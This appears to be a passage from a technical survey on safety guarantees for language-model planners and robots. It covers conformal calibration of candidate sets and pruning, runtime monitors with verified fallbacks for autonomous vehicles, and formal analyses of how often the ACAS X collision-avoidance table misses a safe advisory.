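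CoFineLLM also uses a fixed list of six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. No option on such a list can go unmentioned, but if the designer left out an action that a safe plan needs, calibration on the same list can't reveal the omission.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

When there is no fixed list, a system can keep sampling from the language model until it probably has a good answer. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates when to stop. Its procedure adds each new sample to a set unless the sample looks poor or nearly repeats an earlier one, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough.

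In a simplified example where each sample independently has a 30 percent chance of being acceptable, seven samples are enough for a 90 percent chance of at least one acceptable answer. If each sample's chance is 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,302 samples.

In practice nobody knows this chance, and it differs from one prompt to the next. Quach and colleagues therefore test combinations of three thresholds (for quality, similarity and confidence) on calibration prompts and count how often the resulting set contains no acceptable answer. A combination passes if so few failures would be unlikely at a true failure rate above ε. Suppose there are 100 prompts, ε is 10 percent, and the acceptable chance of wrongly passing a combination, δ, is 5 percent. A combination with four failures passes, because a true rate of 10 percent would produce four or fewer only 2.4 percent of the time. It would produce five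 or fewer 5.8 percent of the time, so a combination with five failures doesn't pass. Testing several combinations requires a further correction.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the set contains at least one acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts. In experiments on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate often came close to the chosen limit but never exceeded it.

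The experiments allowed at most 20 samples per prompt. In the simplified example, a 90 percent target can then be met only if each sample has at least about an 11 percent chance of being acceptable. When a target can't be met, no combination of settings should pass, and the method returns none. That result is useful for a safety argument because the developer learns that the model doesn't produce acceptable answers often enough.

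### Estimating what the samples have missed

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) handles high coverage targets differently. It adds a label, "Everything Else", for every answer the model has not yet produced. A set that includes this label always covers the right answer but gives the user almost no information, so the method is designed to include the label as rarely as possible.

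To decide when the label is necessary, the method estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimate of this quantity is

missing mass ≈ (number of outcomes seen exactly once) / (number of samples).

If 200 samples include six outcomes that appeared exactly once, the estimated probability that the next sample will have a new outcome is 6/200, or 3 percent. When each sample is compared with the other 199, exactly six have an outcome not found among the others, so a further sample should have a new outcome about as often.

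The number of outcomes seen exactly twice indicates how quickly more sampling would reduce the missing mass. Each further sample lowers it by about 2 × (number of outcomes seen twice) / (number of samples)². With ten such outcomes in 200 samples, that is 0.05 percentage points per sample. The method stops sampling a prompt when this reduction becomes too small, which leaves the remaining samples for prompts where they would help.

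Calibration then proceeds as before, but with new scores. Each answer the model produced gets a score between 0 and 1, with more frequent answers scoring lower. "Everything Else" gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. If calibration gives a threshold of 1.6, the set includes "Everything Else" whenever the estimated missing mass is at least 40 percent. At 3 percent, the label scores 1.97 and is excluded.

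Noorani and colleagues compared their method with that of Quach and colleagues. They added the "Everything Else" label to the older method too, and both methods used the same number of samples on average. On school mathematics problems with a target of 95 percent, the newer method's sets included "Everything Else" 16 percent of the time, against 70 percent for the older method. On a task of recognising geometric shapes, with a target of 60 percent, the figures were 7 and 40 percent.

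The 3 percent is an estimate of the chance that the model's next sample will be new, which can differ greatly from the chance that the right plan is missing. If a model produces the same wrong plan 200 times, no plan appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. The coverage guarantee still holds because it comes from calibration tasks with known answers, but it holds on average, so the right plan may still be missing for this task.

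The estimate also depends on what counts as the same outcome. In the experiments, a language model grouped answers it classified as equivalent. If such a model treated "cross the loading bay" and "cross the loading bay after the forklift has left" as one plan, the safer version would never count as missing.

### Calibrating what a search may discard

Qian and colleagues' PAC-CF calibrates pruning inside a search, unlike the methods so far, which decide which options to show or how many to sample. It keeps every option whose score is within a certain gap of the highest, while a fixed rule such as "keep the best two" ignores how close the scores are. In the 24 Game example with scores of 82, 80 and 76, PAC-CF would keep the crucial third option if the permitted gap were at least 6.

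Calibration determines this gap. The original search runs on calibration tasks without PAC-CF, and a verifier then identifies which options led to a solution. At every decision point with at least one such option, PAC-CF measures how far the highest-scoring one fell below the top-scoring option overall. The largest of these distances is the task's calibration score, and PAC-CF sorts these scores across tasks to set the permitted gap, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

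For a new task on which the original search would meet at least one decision point with a valid option, a 95 percent target means that, with probability at least 95 percent, the permitted gap keeps at least one valid option at *every* such point in that search. This guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks and the search method and scoring model are unchanged.

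The theorem doesn't cover decision points that the search can reach only because PAC-CF pruned something differently from the original search. Qian and colleagues checked those by experiment. With a budget of 100 model requests per task, a valid path survived on 97.5 percent of tasks in the 24 Game and 99.8 percent in a block-stacking domain.

They also explain why asking the model to score options repeatedly can't replace calibration. Suppose the model's average score for any option can be wrong by up to *L* points. To discard an option safely, their test must allow for this error in both options' scores and in the margin around each score, so it can work only if the true difference exceeds 4*L*. If *L* is 5 points, the difference must exceed 20, so the test can't discard an option that is truly 15 points worse, however many times the model scores it.

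PAC-CF's practical gains were modest. Across three domains (the 24 Game, block stacking and planning calls to software tools) and five search methods, it reduced model requests by 6 to 9 percent on average. Average performance rose by 1.1 points with a budget of 100 requests, but with 500 the change was too small to distinguish from zero. In the 24 Game, performance fell by 1 to 1.8 points. With ToolTree, a search method that already prunes, performance rose by 4.4 points across the domains when PAC-CF replaced the fixed "keep the best few" rule.

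### Solving more tasks without completeness

If incomplete search does little harm in practice, a planner might not need any of these guarantees. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* offers the best evidence for that view. For each domain in its experiments, a language model wrote a Python program that picks an action in each state. If that action isn't applicable, a wrapper substitutes a random applicable one. The program therefore returns only valid plans, but it may run forever without reaching the goal.

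With a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, the programs solved 563 of 900 tasks in ten domains, and LAMA, a leading complete planner, solved 557. A combination that used either the program alone or a complete search guided by it, whichever did better on small training tasks, solved 630.

All the planners in this comparison were sound, so the experiment varied only completeness. The conclusion that soundness matters rests on earlier studies, in which language models wrote whole plans directly and did poorly even on easy tasks.

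Results also varied widely by domain. The programs solved all 90 tasks in six domains but none in a floor-painting domain or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where LAMA solved 11 and 40 tasks respectively. On several transport tasks, the programs' plans had up to 100 times the plan cost of LAMA's. The experiment didn't measure whether the plans were safe.

### Average coverage

A coverage guarantee can hide the same kind of variation. Suppose the delivery robot's usual route is open on 95 percent of days and blocked on the rest. A planner that always proposes a good option when the route is open, but never when it is blocked, has 95 percent coverage. Quach and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for each type of input.

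A developer can calibrate separately for tasks with blocked routes, but has to anticipate that type of task and collect enough examples. Calibrating to a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would take at least 999 such tasks.

The guarantee also lapses when the tasks change. CoFineLLM kept its coverage in one such test, where 98 percent of its plans were correct across 80 missions in a smaller grid with new objects. This is encouraging for similar changes, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Developers have to recalibrate PAC-CF whenever they change the scoring model, the search method or the domain, so each model upgrade cancels the old guarantee.

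### Acceptable plans and safe plans

Every guarantee in this section depends on what counted as right or acceptable during calibration. Quach and colleagues accepted an X-ray report if an automatic classifier found the same 14 labels in it as in a radiologist's report. In PAC-CF, an option is valid if it leads to a solution the verifier accepts.

If the delivery robot's verifier accepts any route that reaches the destination, all four routes are acceptable. A planner that proposes only route A, which has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, then has perfect coverage.

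The remedy is to accept only routes that meet the safety limit, here a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Only D qualifies. If the planner rarely proposes D, this will show up in calibration, because the method will either be unable to reach its target or produce sets that usually include "Everything Else". The safety check used for calibration is allowed to be too strict. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the check rejects some acceptable answers, as long as it never accepts an unacceptable one.

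This remedy works less well for PAC-CF. Its guarantee applies only to tasks where the original search finds an acceptable solution, because otherwise there is no valid option to score. If the language model never proposes D, the task drops out of the calibration data. PAC-CF could therefore achieve 95 percent coverage for safe routes even if the planner finds no safe route on most tasks. Anyone who cites the coverage figure should also report how many tasks dropped out.

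### Safe plans that the model almost never proposes

Missing mass weights each plan by how often the model would propose it, not by how much harm the plan would prevent. If the model proposes D once in 10,000 samples, leaving D out adds only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass, so an estimate of 3 percent would look the same whether or not D existed.

Two hundred samples would have only about a 2 percent chance of including D. If D doesn't appear in them, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the model proposes it less than about 1.5 percent of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing D at least once, and someone would still have to recognise it as the safe route.

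## What can a runtime monitor guarantee when the planner offers no safe plan?

Even a planner with good statistical coverage will sometimes propose nothing acceptable, and a moving robot still has to do something. A runtime monitor checks each proposed plan and switches to a fallback when none passes. The monitor can keep the robot safe without any guarantee about the planner, provided the fallback has been verified, but it can't guarantee that the robot reaches its goal.

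### Simplex and shielding

The usual design goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes it as a high-performance controller combined with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is at risk. The design has four parts: an untrusted planner, a monitor that checks its output, a verified fallback, and a rule for switching from the planner to the fallback.

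Shielding is a variant in which the monitor overrides individual unsafe actions. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a robot's planner proposes 16 short motions, and a learned model ranks them by expected progress and risk. A shield removes every motion that fails any of eight fixed checks, including those for collisions, joint limits, stability and forbidden areas. The robot then starts on the highest-ranked motion that remains. Because the ranking can't restore a removed motion, the robot executes only motions that pass all eight checks, however poor the learned model is. A large penalty for risk in the ranking wouldn't guarantee this, since a sufficiently wrong model could still rank an unsafe motion first.

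This guarantee covers what the robot executes, so it doesn't depend on which motions the planner failed to propose. Suppose the delivery robot's planner has pruned D, the only route within the operator's risk limit of 1 in 1,000. The monitor rejects A, B and C, and the robot stays at the depot. The delivery isn't made, but nobody gets hurt as long as staying at the depot is harmless.

### The induction argument

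A monitor that checks only the next action can approve a step into a state with no safe continuation. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, needs 2 metres to stop, and plans one second at a time. It can see 5 metres of clear floor before a blind corner. One more second at full speed leaves 3 metres, which is enough to stop. If the corner still blocks the view, another second leaves only 1 metre. A monitor that looks for collisions within the next second would approve this step, and if there is a wall behind the corner, the robot would hit it at about 1.4 metres per second even while braking. A monitor that also requires room to stop would reject the step, and the robot would halt with a metre to spare. One of the eight checks that Zhong and colleagues use requires that the robot be able to carry out its verified braking manoeuvre from wherever the executed part of the motion ends.

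Fail-safe planning turns this requirement into a guarantee for the whole journey.

1. Before it moves, the robot has a verified fallback. This is a plan that leads safely to a state where the robot can remain safely for as long as necessary.
2. Each new proposal consists of a short stretch to execute now and a new fallback that begins where the stretch ends. The monitor accepts the proposal only if it can verify both parts.
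3. If the monitor accepts, the robot executes the stretch, and the new fallback replaces the old one.
4. If the monitor rejects the proposal, or if none arrives in time, the robot follows its old fallback. The remainder of that fallback is still verified.

The robot starts with a verified fallback, and every step preserves this property, so by induction it always has one. This holds even if the planner never proposes anything, in which case the robot stays in its first safe state.

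Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, express the underlying condition with sets. Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state that follows when a vehicle in state *x* applies the control input *u*. A set *X* of safe states is *control-invariant* if

for every *x* in *X*, there is some *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *X*.

An unsolvability certificate also describes a set that the robot never leaves, but it requires *every* applicable action to keep the robot in the set. The monitor needs only one such action per state, so even an incomplete search can supply a fallback.

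### What breaks the argument

The first step fails if the robot starts in a state that has no safe continuation. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) tested a driving system with a monitor in 1,118 simulated scenarios. Five of the 16 remaining at-fault collisions came from scenarios that began in a collision or immediately before an unavoidable one.

The second step requires a forecast of where other road users might be while the fallback runs. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 4 metres from the vehicle's path and could walk at 2 metres per second. A forecast that keeps the pedestrian standing shows no conflict, even though the pedestrian could reach the path in two seconds. The guarantee therefore needs an over-approximation, a region that includes every position the pedestrian could reach. Mosaic's forecast instead keeps every road user at its current speed and direction.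 Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 collisions to the limits of this forecast and to noise in the perception data.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, compute worst-case regions for road users the vehicle can see and for any that might be hidden. The guarantee covers hidden road users only if they obey the traffic rules, so it may not cover a hidden cyclist who runs a red light.

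Nyberg and colleagues also assume perfect perception within the vehicle's line of sight. Perception errors undermine every later check, because the monitor may verify a fallback through space that isn't empty. Zhong and colleagues mention transparent obstacles that a depth sensor misses, and loads that change the stopping distance. Treating unseen space as empty can also lead the monitor to verify a fallback through occupied space. Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 2024 where another vehicle blocked the view, though the collision reports assign no blame. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car in one collision and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a car turning left.

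The monitor must also check what the robot will actually do. In an example from *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a robot must never enter a construction area, and its plan is the single action "go to the hall". The monitor approves the plan because the plan doesn't mention the construction area, but the navigation software then sends the robot through that area. Before checking an action, *GARV* expands it into the places the robot will pass through, which exposed the hazard in all 12 cases designed to contain one. If the software can choose between several routes, the monitor has to check them all or force the software to take a safe one. In the delivery example, "take the parcel to its destination" could mean route A or route D. The resulting certificates are valid only if the map and the description of the navigation software are accurate.

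### Proving an escape route before moving

Some planners build the fallback into the search itself. A *real-time search* must return the next action within a fixed time, even if it hasn't found a complete plan, so it may step into a dead end just beyond the part it has explored. *Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) describes traditional real-time search as inherently incomplete wherever dead ends exist for this reason.

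*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) describes SafeRTS, a 2018 method that looks for an escape route before committing to a move. In the paper, a state is safe if some path leads from it to the goal. The user supplies a test that marks states that are likely to be safe, such as those in the obstacle-free lowest levels of a simulated airspace. The user also supplies an estimate of the distance to the nearest marked state.

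1. It searches towards the goal as A* does, initially for ten expansions.
2. It takes the most promising state on the list and searches from there for a marked state. A path to one is a *safety proof*.
3. If this second search uses up the same number of expansions without success, SafeRTS doubles the budget for the next round. After a success, it resets the budget to ten. It repeats steps 1 to 3 until the time for this decision runs out.
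4. Among the waiting states that have a proven state on the path to them, it selects the most promising. The robot moves towards it, but only as far as the last proven state.

If no waiting state qualifies, the robot stays where it is, provided the task includes an action that leaves the state unchanged. Otherwise the search fails. Waiting in moving traffic wouldn't count as such an action, because the other vehicles' positions change.

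The safety proofs hold only if the user's test never marks a dead end as safe, and nothing guarantees that it won't. If the test does mark one, SafeRTS can lead the robot into it.

SafeRTS devotes about half its effort to safety, so it doesn't explore as far towards the goal. According to Cserna and colleagues, it still avoided dead ends far more often than LSS-LRTA*, an ordinary real-time search.

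Their improved method, RTFS, completes the search towards the goal before it attempts any safety proofs. Suppose the nearest marked state is six steps from a state *x*, and the path to it passes through a state *y* two steps from *x*. SafeRTS might search all six steps from *x*. If the search towards the goal reaches *y* first, a proof from *y* needs only four steps, and it also shows that *x* is safe, because the robot can get from *x* to *y*. Cserna and colleagues prove that delaying the safety proofs never increases the number of expansions needed to prove the same states safe.

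The comparison used a simulated airspace where an aircraft flies faster at higher altitudes but meets obstacles above the lowest levels. Safety was much harder to prove at higher speeds. At altitude 3, 95 percent of states were safe and a proof took 4 steps on average. At altitude 10, the figures were 70 percent and 14 steps, and at altitude 19 they were 6 percent and 32 steps.

A version of RTFS configured to resemble SafeRTS flew faster on average than SafeRTS. But on a racetrack, SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when planning time was short to medium, and in a traffic simulation neither method was consistently better. Cserna and colleagues concluded that the racetrack is unsuitable for evaluating such methods, but the results could also mean that the advantage depends on the domain. Since both methods avoided every dead end in these tests, the experiments give no evidence that RTFS is safer.

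### When the monitor rejects every proposal

Zhong and colleagues specify four responses for when none of the proposed motions passes the shield. The robot first brakes to a safe stop. Engineers verify this manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot may operate, so it is always available if their model of the robot and its surroundings is right. To get moving again, the robot can then reverse to the last state that had an acceptable motion, request more and shorter proposals from the planner, or call a human operator.

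When the monitor has rejected every proposal, the log shouldn't record that no safe plan exists, just as it shouldn't after an interrupted search. The monitor may have rejected a safe plan because of an overcautious forecast, so the log should also include the reason for each rejection.

A second planner can sometimes supply a safe plan when the first does not. Mosaic combines a rule-based planner with a learned one and checks both proposals at every time step. The rule-based planner's proposal failed the check in 0.45 percent of steps and the learned planner's in 0.37 percent. If these failures were independent, both proposals would fail in about 0.0017 percent of steps. Both failed in 197 of 166,806 steps, or 0.12 percent, about 70 times as often. Some traffic situations are presumably difficult for any planner, and an error in the shared forecast can make the monitor reject both proposals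 at once.

The second planner also did not measurably reduce collisions. With the same monitor, the rule-based planner alone had 17 at-fault collisions, the learned planner alone had 15, and the two combined had 16. Adding the second planner did improve the driving, and the vehicle scored zero in fewer scenarios.

### Emergency brakes that skip the check

When both proposals fail, Mosaic brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, a manoeuvre that "does not need to pass verification". *AutoAgent0* (2026) presents another monitored driving system whose last resort is also braking that skips the check for ordinary plans. The paper acknowledges that this braking doesn't carry the same assurance as a verified plan.

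When the planner offers no safe plan, the monitor can reasonably skip the check on braking, because rejecting the brake would leave the vehicle with no action to take. The monitor must check earlier, while it can still reject a plan that would make braking ineffective. Zhong and colleagues include this earlier check, but Mosaic checks only for predicted at-fault collisions within the next two seconds.

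A rough calculation suggests when two seconds is enough. A vehicle moving at speed *v* with braking rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If it would hit a stationary obstacle in two seconds at its current speed, the obstacle is 2*v* away, so the vehicle can stop before reaching it as long as *v* is at most 4*a*. At Mosaic's braking rate, this limit is 32 metres per second, or about 115 kilometres per hour. At the 4.05 metres per second squared that the two planners originally used for emergencies, it is about 58 kilometres per hour. The calculation assumes good grip and immediate full braking, and it doesn't cover vehicles that turn across the path.

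All three systems reduced collisions in simulation. The table isolates the effect of the monitor as far as the experiments allow.

| System | Check on the emergency stop | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, shield only | In advance, for all operating states | 18% of episodes | 4% of episodes | Robot got stuck in 17% of episodes, up from 12% |
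| Mosaic | None | 40 in 1,118 scenarios | 16 in 1,118 scenarios | Driving score rose from 92.8 to 94.2 |
| AutoAgent0, verification only | None | 0.445 per route | 0.095 per route | Completed routes fell from 63.4% to 60.0% |

These figures can't show which design is safest, because the tasks and the ways of counting collisions differ. Verifying the stop in advance also did not eliminate collisions. Every motion in that system had passed the shield or belonged to the fallback, so the remaining 4 percent must come from something the checks don't model or from a software error.

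The original planners in Mosaic already had weaker checks of their own, and each had 25 at-fault collisions when it drove alone. The shared monitor and the stronger brake reduced that number by about a third.

In AutoAgent0, improving the monitor's representation of the scene raised the share of completed routes to 74.0 percent and lowered collisions to 0.050 per route. In the full system, a vision-language model provides the fallback when every ordinary plan fails. It selects from 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, and the monitor checks the resulting plan. Completed routes rose to 83.4 percent, but collisions nearly tripled to 0.145 per route, since driving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Choosing the manoeuvres at random was worse than just braking, with 73.0 percent of routes completed and 0.210 collisions per route.

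The simulator paused for a median of 4.2 seconds per request while the language model worked. A real car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel 58 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore don't show that a car would be protected during such a delay on the road, and that a separate safety controller would have to keep it safe.

### How often the fallback runs

A robot that never moves has few collisions, so a low collision rate alone is not enough to judge a monitored system. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that developers should also report how often each type of fallback occurs. In their tests, the shield alone triggered a fallback in 11 percent of episodes. Adding the learned ranking reduced this to 8 percent, while collisions fell from 4 to 3 percent and successful episodes rose from 55 to 62 percent.

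The collision rate alone can be misleading. In one comparison, a robot that chose at random among the motions that passed the shield collided in 7 percent of episodes, while a robot that used the learned ranking without a shield collided in 9 percent. But the random robot completed only 31 percent of its tasks, compared with 59 percent for the other, and got stuck more than twice as often.

*AutoAgent0* reports a similar trade-off in how strict the monitor is. At the strictest setting, the system had no collisions on 34 test routes, but it ran out of time on 12 of them. The standard setting led to two collisions and two timeouts.

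A fallback's reported frequency also depends on what is counted. Mosaic's emergency brake was active in 197 time steps, or 0.12 percent of the total. Scenarios average about 149 steps, so those 197 steps could be concentrated in a handful of scenarios or spread over as many as 18 percent of them. Zhong and colleagues count episodes, and *AutoAgent0* reports 20.3 recovery attempts per kilometre, so readers can't compare the three systems' rates. The number of separate interventions per hour or per kilometre, and how long each one lasted, would be more informative.

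### When stopping is dangerous

The induction argument requires the fallback to end in a state where the robot can safely remain. A warehouse robot that stops in an empty corridor meets this condition. A car that stops in a fast motorway lane may not, because its safety depends on every driver behind it braking in time. A fixed-wing aircraft can't pause at all, as Cserna notes, so collision-avoidance systems advise pilots to climb or descend.

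Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a loading bay where forklifts drive at up to 4 metres per second. Stopping in the middle could cause a collision, so the verified fallback inside the bay has to be finishing the crossing. If that takes four seconds, the monitor may let the robot enter only when no forklift could be within 16 metres of its path, including any that the robot can't see. Stopping remains a good fallback until the last point where the robot can still stop outside the bay. From there, the fallback has to switch to finishing the crossing.

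Even where stopping is safe, a planner that doesn't account for the monitor may cause frequent hard braking. Nyberg and colleagues therefore plan for both the monitor's worst case and the likely one. As their vehicle approaches a blind junction, it plans one response for a clear road and another in case a car appears. It starts with a movement that keeps both responses possible, which usually means slowing down a little earlier. The monitor is then less likely to reject every proposal.

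Zheng and colleagues call this approach *proactive*. A *reactive* method waits until the vehicle has observed or reliably inferred the hazard, so its guarantee depends on detecting the hazard in time.

### Safe steps towards a failed mission

A monitor can approve every step and still let the robot reach a position from which it can't complete its task. Suppose routes A and D separate at the first junction, and A begins with a harmless one-way corridor. A monitor that checks only whether the robot can stop safely approves each step into the corridor. At the far end, it rejects the dangerous part of route A, and the robot stops without harming anyone but can't turn back to take route D. A test for safe states in Cserna and colleagues' sense would have kept the robot out of the corridor, provided the goal was defined as arriving within the permitted risk.

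Tsai and Hariri studied this problem in a driving simulator. A vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its destination within a limited budget. They inserted faulty commands that broke these requirements without necessarily causing a collision. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the vehicle completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

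Their own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would make either safe driving or the rest of the mission impossible. It raised the success rate to 73 percent over 108 runs. Predicting only one step ahead gave 52 percent and triggered about three times as many fallbacks as predicting four steps ahead, because the monitor detected problems too late. However, in runs without faulty commands, predicting four steps ahead made the monitor reject 8 percent of the feasible commands.

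The fallback activated in all 30 missions that still failed, and 24 of them also involved a driving-safety failure. It only kept the vehicle in its lane and slowed it down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri recommend adding stronger recovery manoeuvres and mission replanning. Replanning will help only if the planner can still return a plan that completes the mission from the vehicle's current position.

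## How often does a system miss a safe option that exists?

When a monitor has rejected every proposal, the log alone doesn't show whether the planner missed a safe plan or none existed. An evaluator has to determine independently which actions were safe in each situation, then count the situations where the system failed to choose a safe action although one existed, and separately count those with no safe action. *Debugging a Policy* applies the same principle to learned policies, which are functions that pick an action for each state. It counts a state as a bug only if another policy would have done better, which excludes unavoidable failures.

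Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips, and a separate calculation finds a route within the risk limit for 800 of them. The robot takes such a route on 760 trips and misses it on 40, so its miss rate is 40 in 800, or 5 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 trips would understate the rate at 4 percent, because the other 200 trips had no acceptable route to miss. Counting those 200 as misses too would raise the rate to 24 percent, even though no planner could have made those trips safely.

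### The ACAS X study

A 2015 study made this kind of count for ACAS X, a system that advises airline pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS.

ACAS X is an optimised lookup table, not a search planner. Its designers assigned probabilities to how aircraft might move during an encounter and used this model to compute scores in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how the system scores every possible advisory in flight and issues the highest-scoring one. It prunes no advisories, so when it misses a safe one, the scores are the cause. The study therefore illustrates how to measure missed options, but its figures don't indicate how often a search planner would miss them.

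*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines the version of ACAS X for crewed aircraft. This version has 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and can also report "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

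The analysis had three steps.

1. For each advisory, they described a *safe region*, meaning all the positions and speeds of the other aircraft (the intruder) for which following the advisory prevents a near-collision. For example, a pilot who has to climb at 1,500 feet per minute follows a curve up to that rate and then a straight line. An intruder that stays more than 100 feet below this path is safe even if the pilot climbs faster than required.
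2. They proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.
3. They compared the regions with the table's advice at every grid point.

The grid combines seven quantities.

| Quantity | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Direction of relative horizontal motion | 187 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 37 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
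| Vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft | 25 |
| Vertical speed of the intruder | 25 |
| Vertical separation | 45 |
| Current advisory, and whether the pilot seems to be following it | 33 |

Multiplying these gives 648,591,384,375 points. Simulating every possible future from each point would have been infeasible, but the proved regions reduced each check to evaluating a formula.

Jeannin and colleagues assumed that pilots take 3 seconds to react and found 15,160,434,734 points (2.3 percent) where the table's advice was not provably safe but another advisory was. With an immediate reaction, the number rose to 15,639,730,729 (2.4 percent), possibly because a faster pilot can escape from more situations, which leaves more safe options for the table to miss.

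The true miss rate must be at least 2.3 percent, because the published total includes points where no advisory would have been safe. The study counts these points together with those where the table's advice was safe, so readers can't exclude them. If points with no safe advisory made up a quarter of the grid, the miss rate would be 3.1 percent.

### Two counterexamples

In one of the immediate-reaction cases, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still about 1,800 feet apart. When they are 500 feet apart horizontally, the climbing aircraft is more than 700 feet above the other.

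The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after about six seconds, roughly 155 feet above the starting altitude, and the intruder continues to descend towards that level. When the horizontal distance reaches 500 feet, the aircraft are only about 70 feet apart vertically. The advice turns a safe crossing into a near-collision that the advisory "maintain climb" would have avoided. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve that estimate.

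Other counterexamples are much less alarming. In one, the intruder is 1,000 feet above and descending, and the table's output is "clear of conflict". The pilot may then start to climb, and even if the system orders a descent one second later, the vertical separation falls to 99.84 feet, about two inches below the limit. Both cases add one miss to the count, so the count needs to be accompanied by a measure of severity.

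### Limits of the count

The safe regions assume perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line, and a pilot who follows one advisory for the rest of the encounter. In reality, ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that it would later correct its advice in many of the counterexamples, so the count is too high in that respect.

The estimate may be too low in other respects. Between grid points, the system interpolates and can issue an advisory that isn't the best one at any of the surrounding points. The comparison did not cover these cases or the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

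The count gives every grid point equal weight, no matter how rarely aircraft get into the situation it represents. The vertical grid has steps of 50 feet when the aircraft are within 400 feet of each other vertically, and steps of up to 4,000 feet when they are far apart. Close encounters therefore make up a much larger share of the grid points than of real flights. To estimate how often pilots would receive such advice, an evaluator would have to weight each point by how often that situation occurs.

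### Three proposed fixes

Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself:

- **Change the optimisation.** The designers recompute the table with a prohibitive score for any advisory outside its safe region. This corrects the problem at its source, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.
- **Check the final advice.** An added component replaces unsafe advice with a safe advisory, as a runtime monitor would. This gives a strong guarantee as long as the assumptions about both aircraft hold.
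- **Add a score in flight.** ACAS X already adjusts its scores for factors such as the ground, so the safe regions could become one more adjustment. This is the easiest to integrate, but its effect depends on how it interacts with the other adjustments.

The second option works well here because the component can test all 16 advisories itself. A monitor for a planner with an open-ended set of actions could also reject a bad plan, but it would have no fixed list from which to choose a replacement.

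### Later verification

Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues removed some of these limits in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017). They studied encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X, and they accepted an advisory if later advice could still make it safe. The system missed a safe option at 29,295 of the 589,560 selected grid points (5 percent). The points and the test both differed from those of 2015, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

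They then simulated the full system from those 29,295 points, and about one in nine of the missed options (3,301) led to a near-collision. All 3,301 had a horizontal closing speed of only 10 to 200 feet per second, which keeps the aircraft near each other for a long time. This pattern revealed a flawed assumption about how long two aircraft can stay close, which the developers were working on when the paper appeared.

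Kouskoulas and colleagues also report that some of the earlier counterexamples would not be resolved. That ruled out proving the whole system safe, so the team turned to guarantees for particular situations and to describing the design's trade-offs.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) extended the safe regions to intruders that manoeuvre. It treats the encounter as a game and proves that, from certain positions, the pilot has a manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision whatever the intruder does. The proof requires a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy is guaranteed to escape an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre the pilot's own.

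In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues compressed such tables into neural networks to save memory, using a simplified system with nine possible outputs. They divided the situations where one advisory is unsafe but another is safe into 42,032 small regions. In 3,957 of them (9.4 percent), a verification program found a point where the network gave the unsafe advisory. In about two thirds of these errors, the output was "clear of conflict", which means the network gave no advice when it should have.

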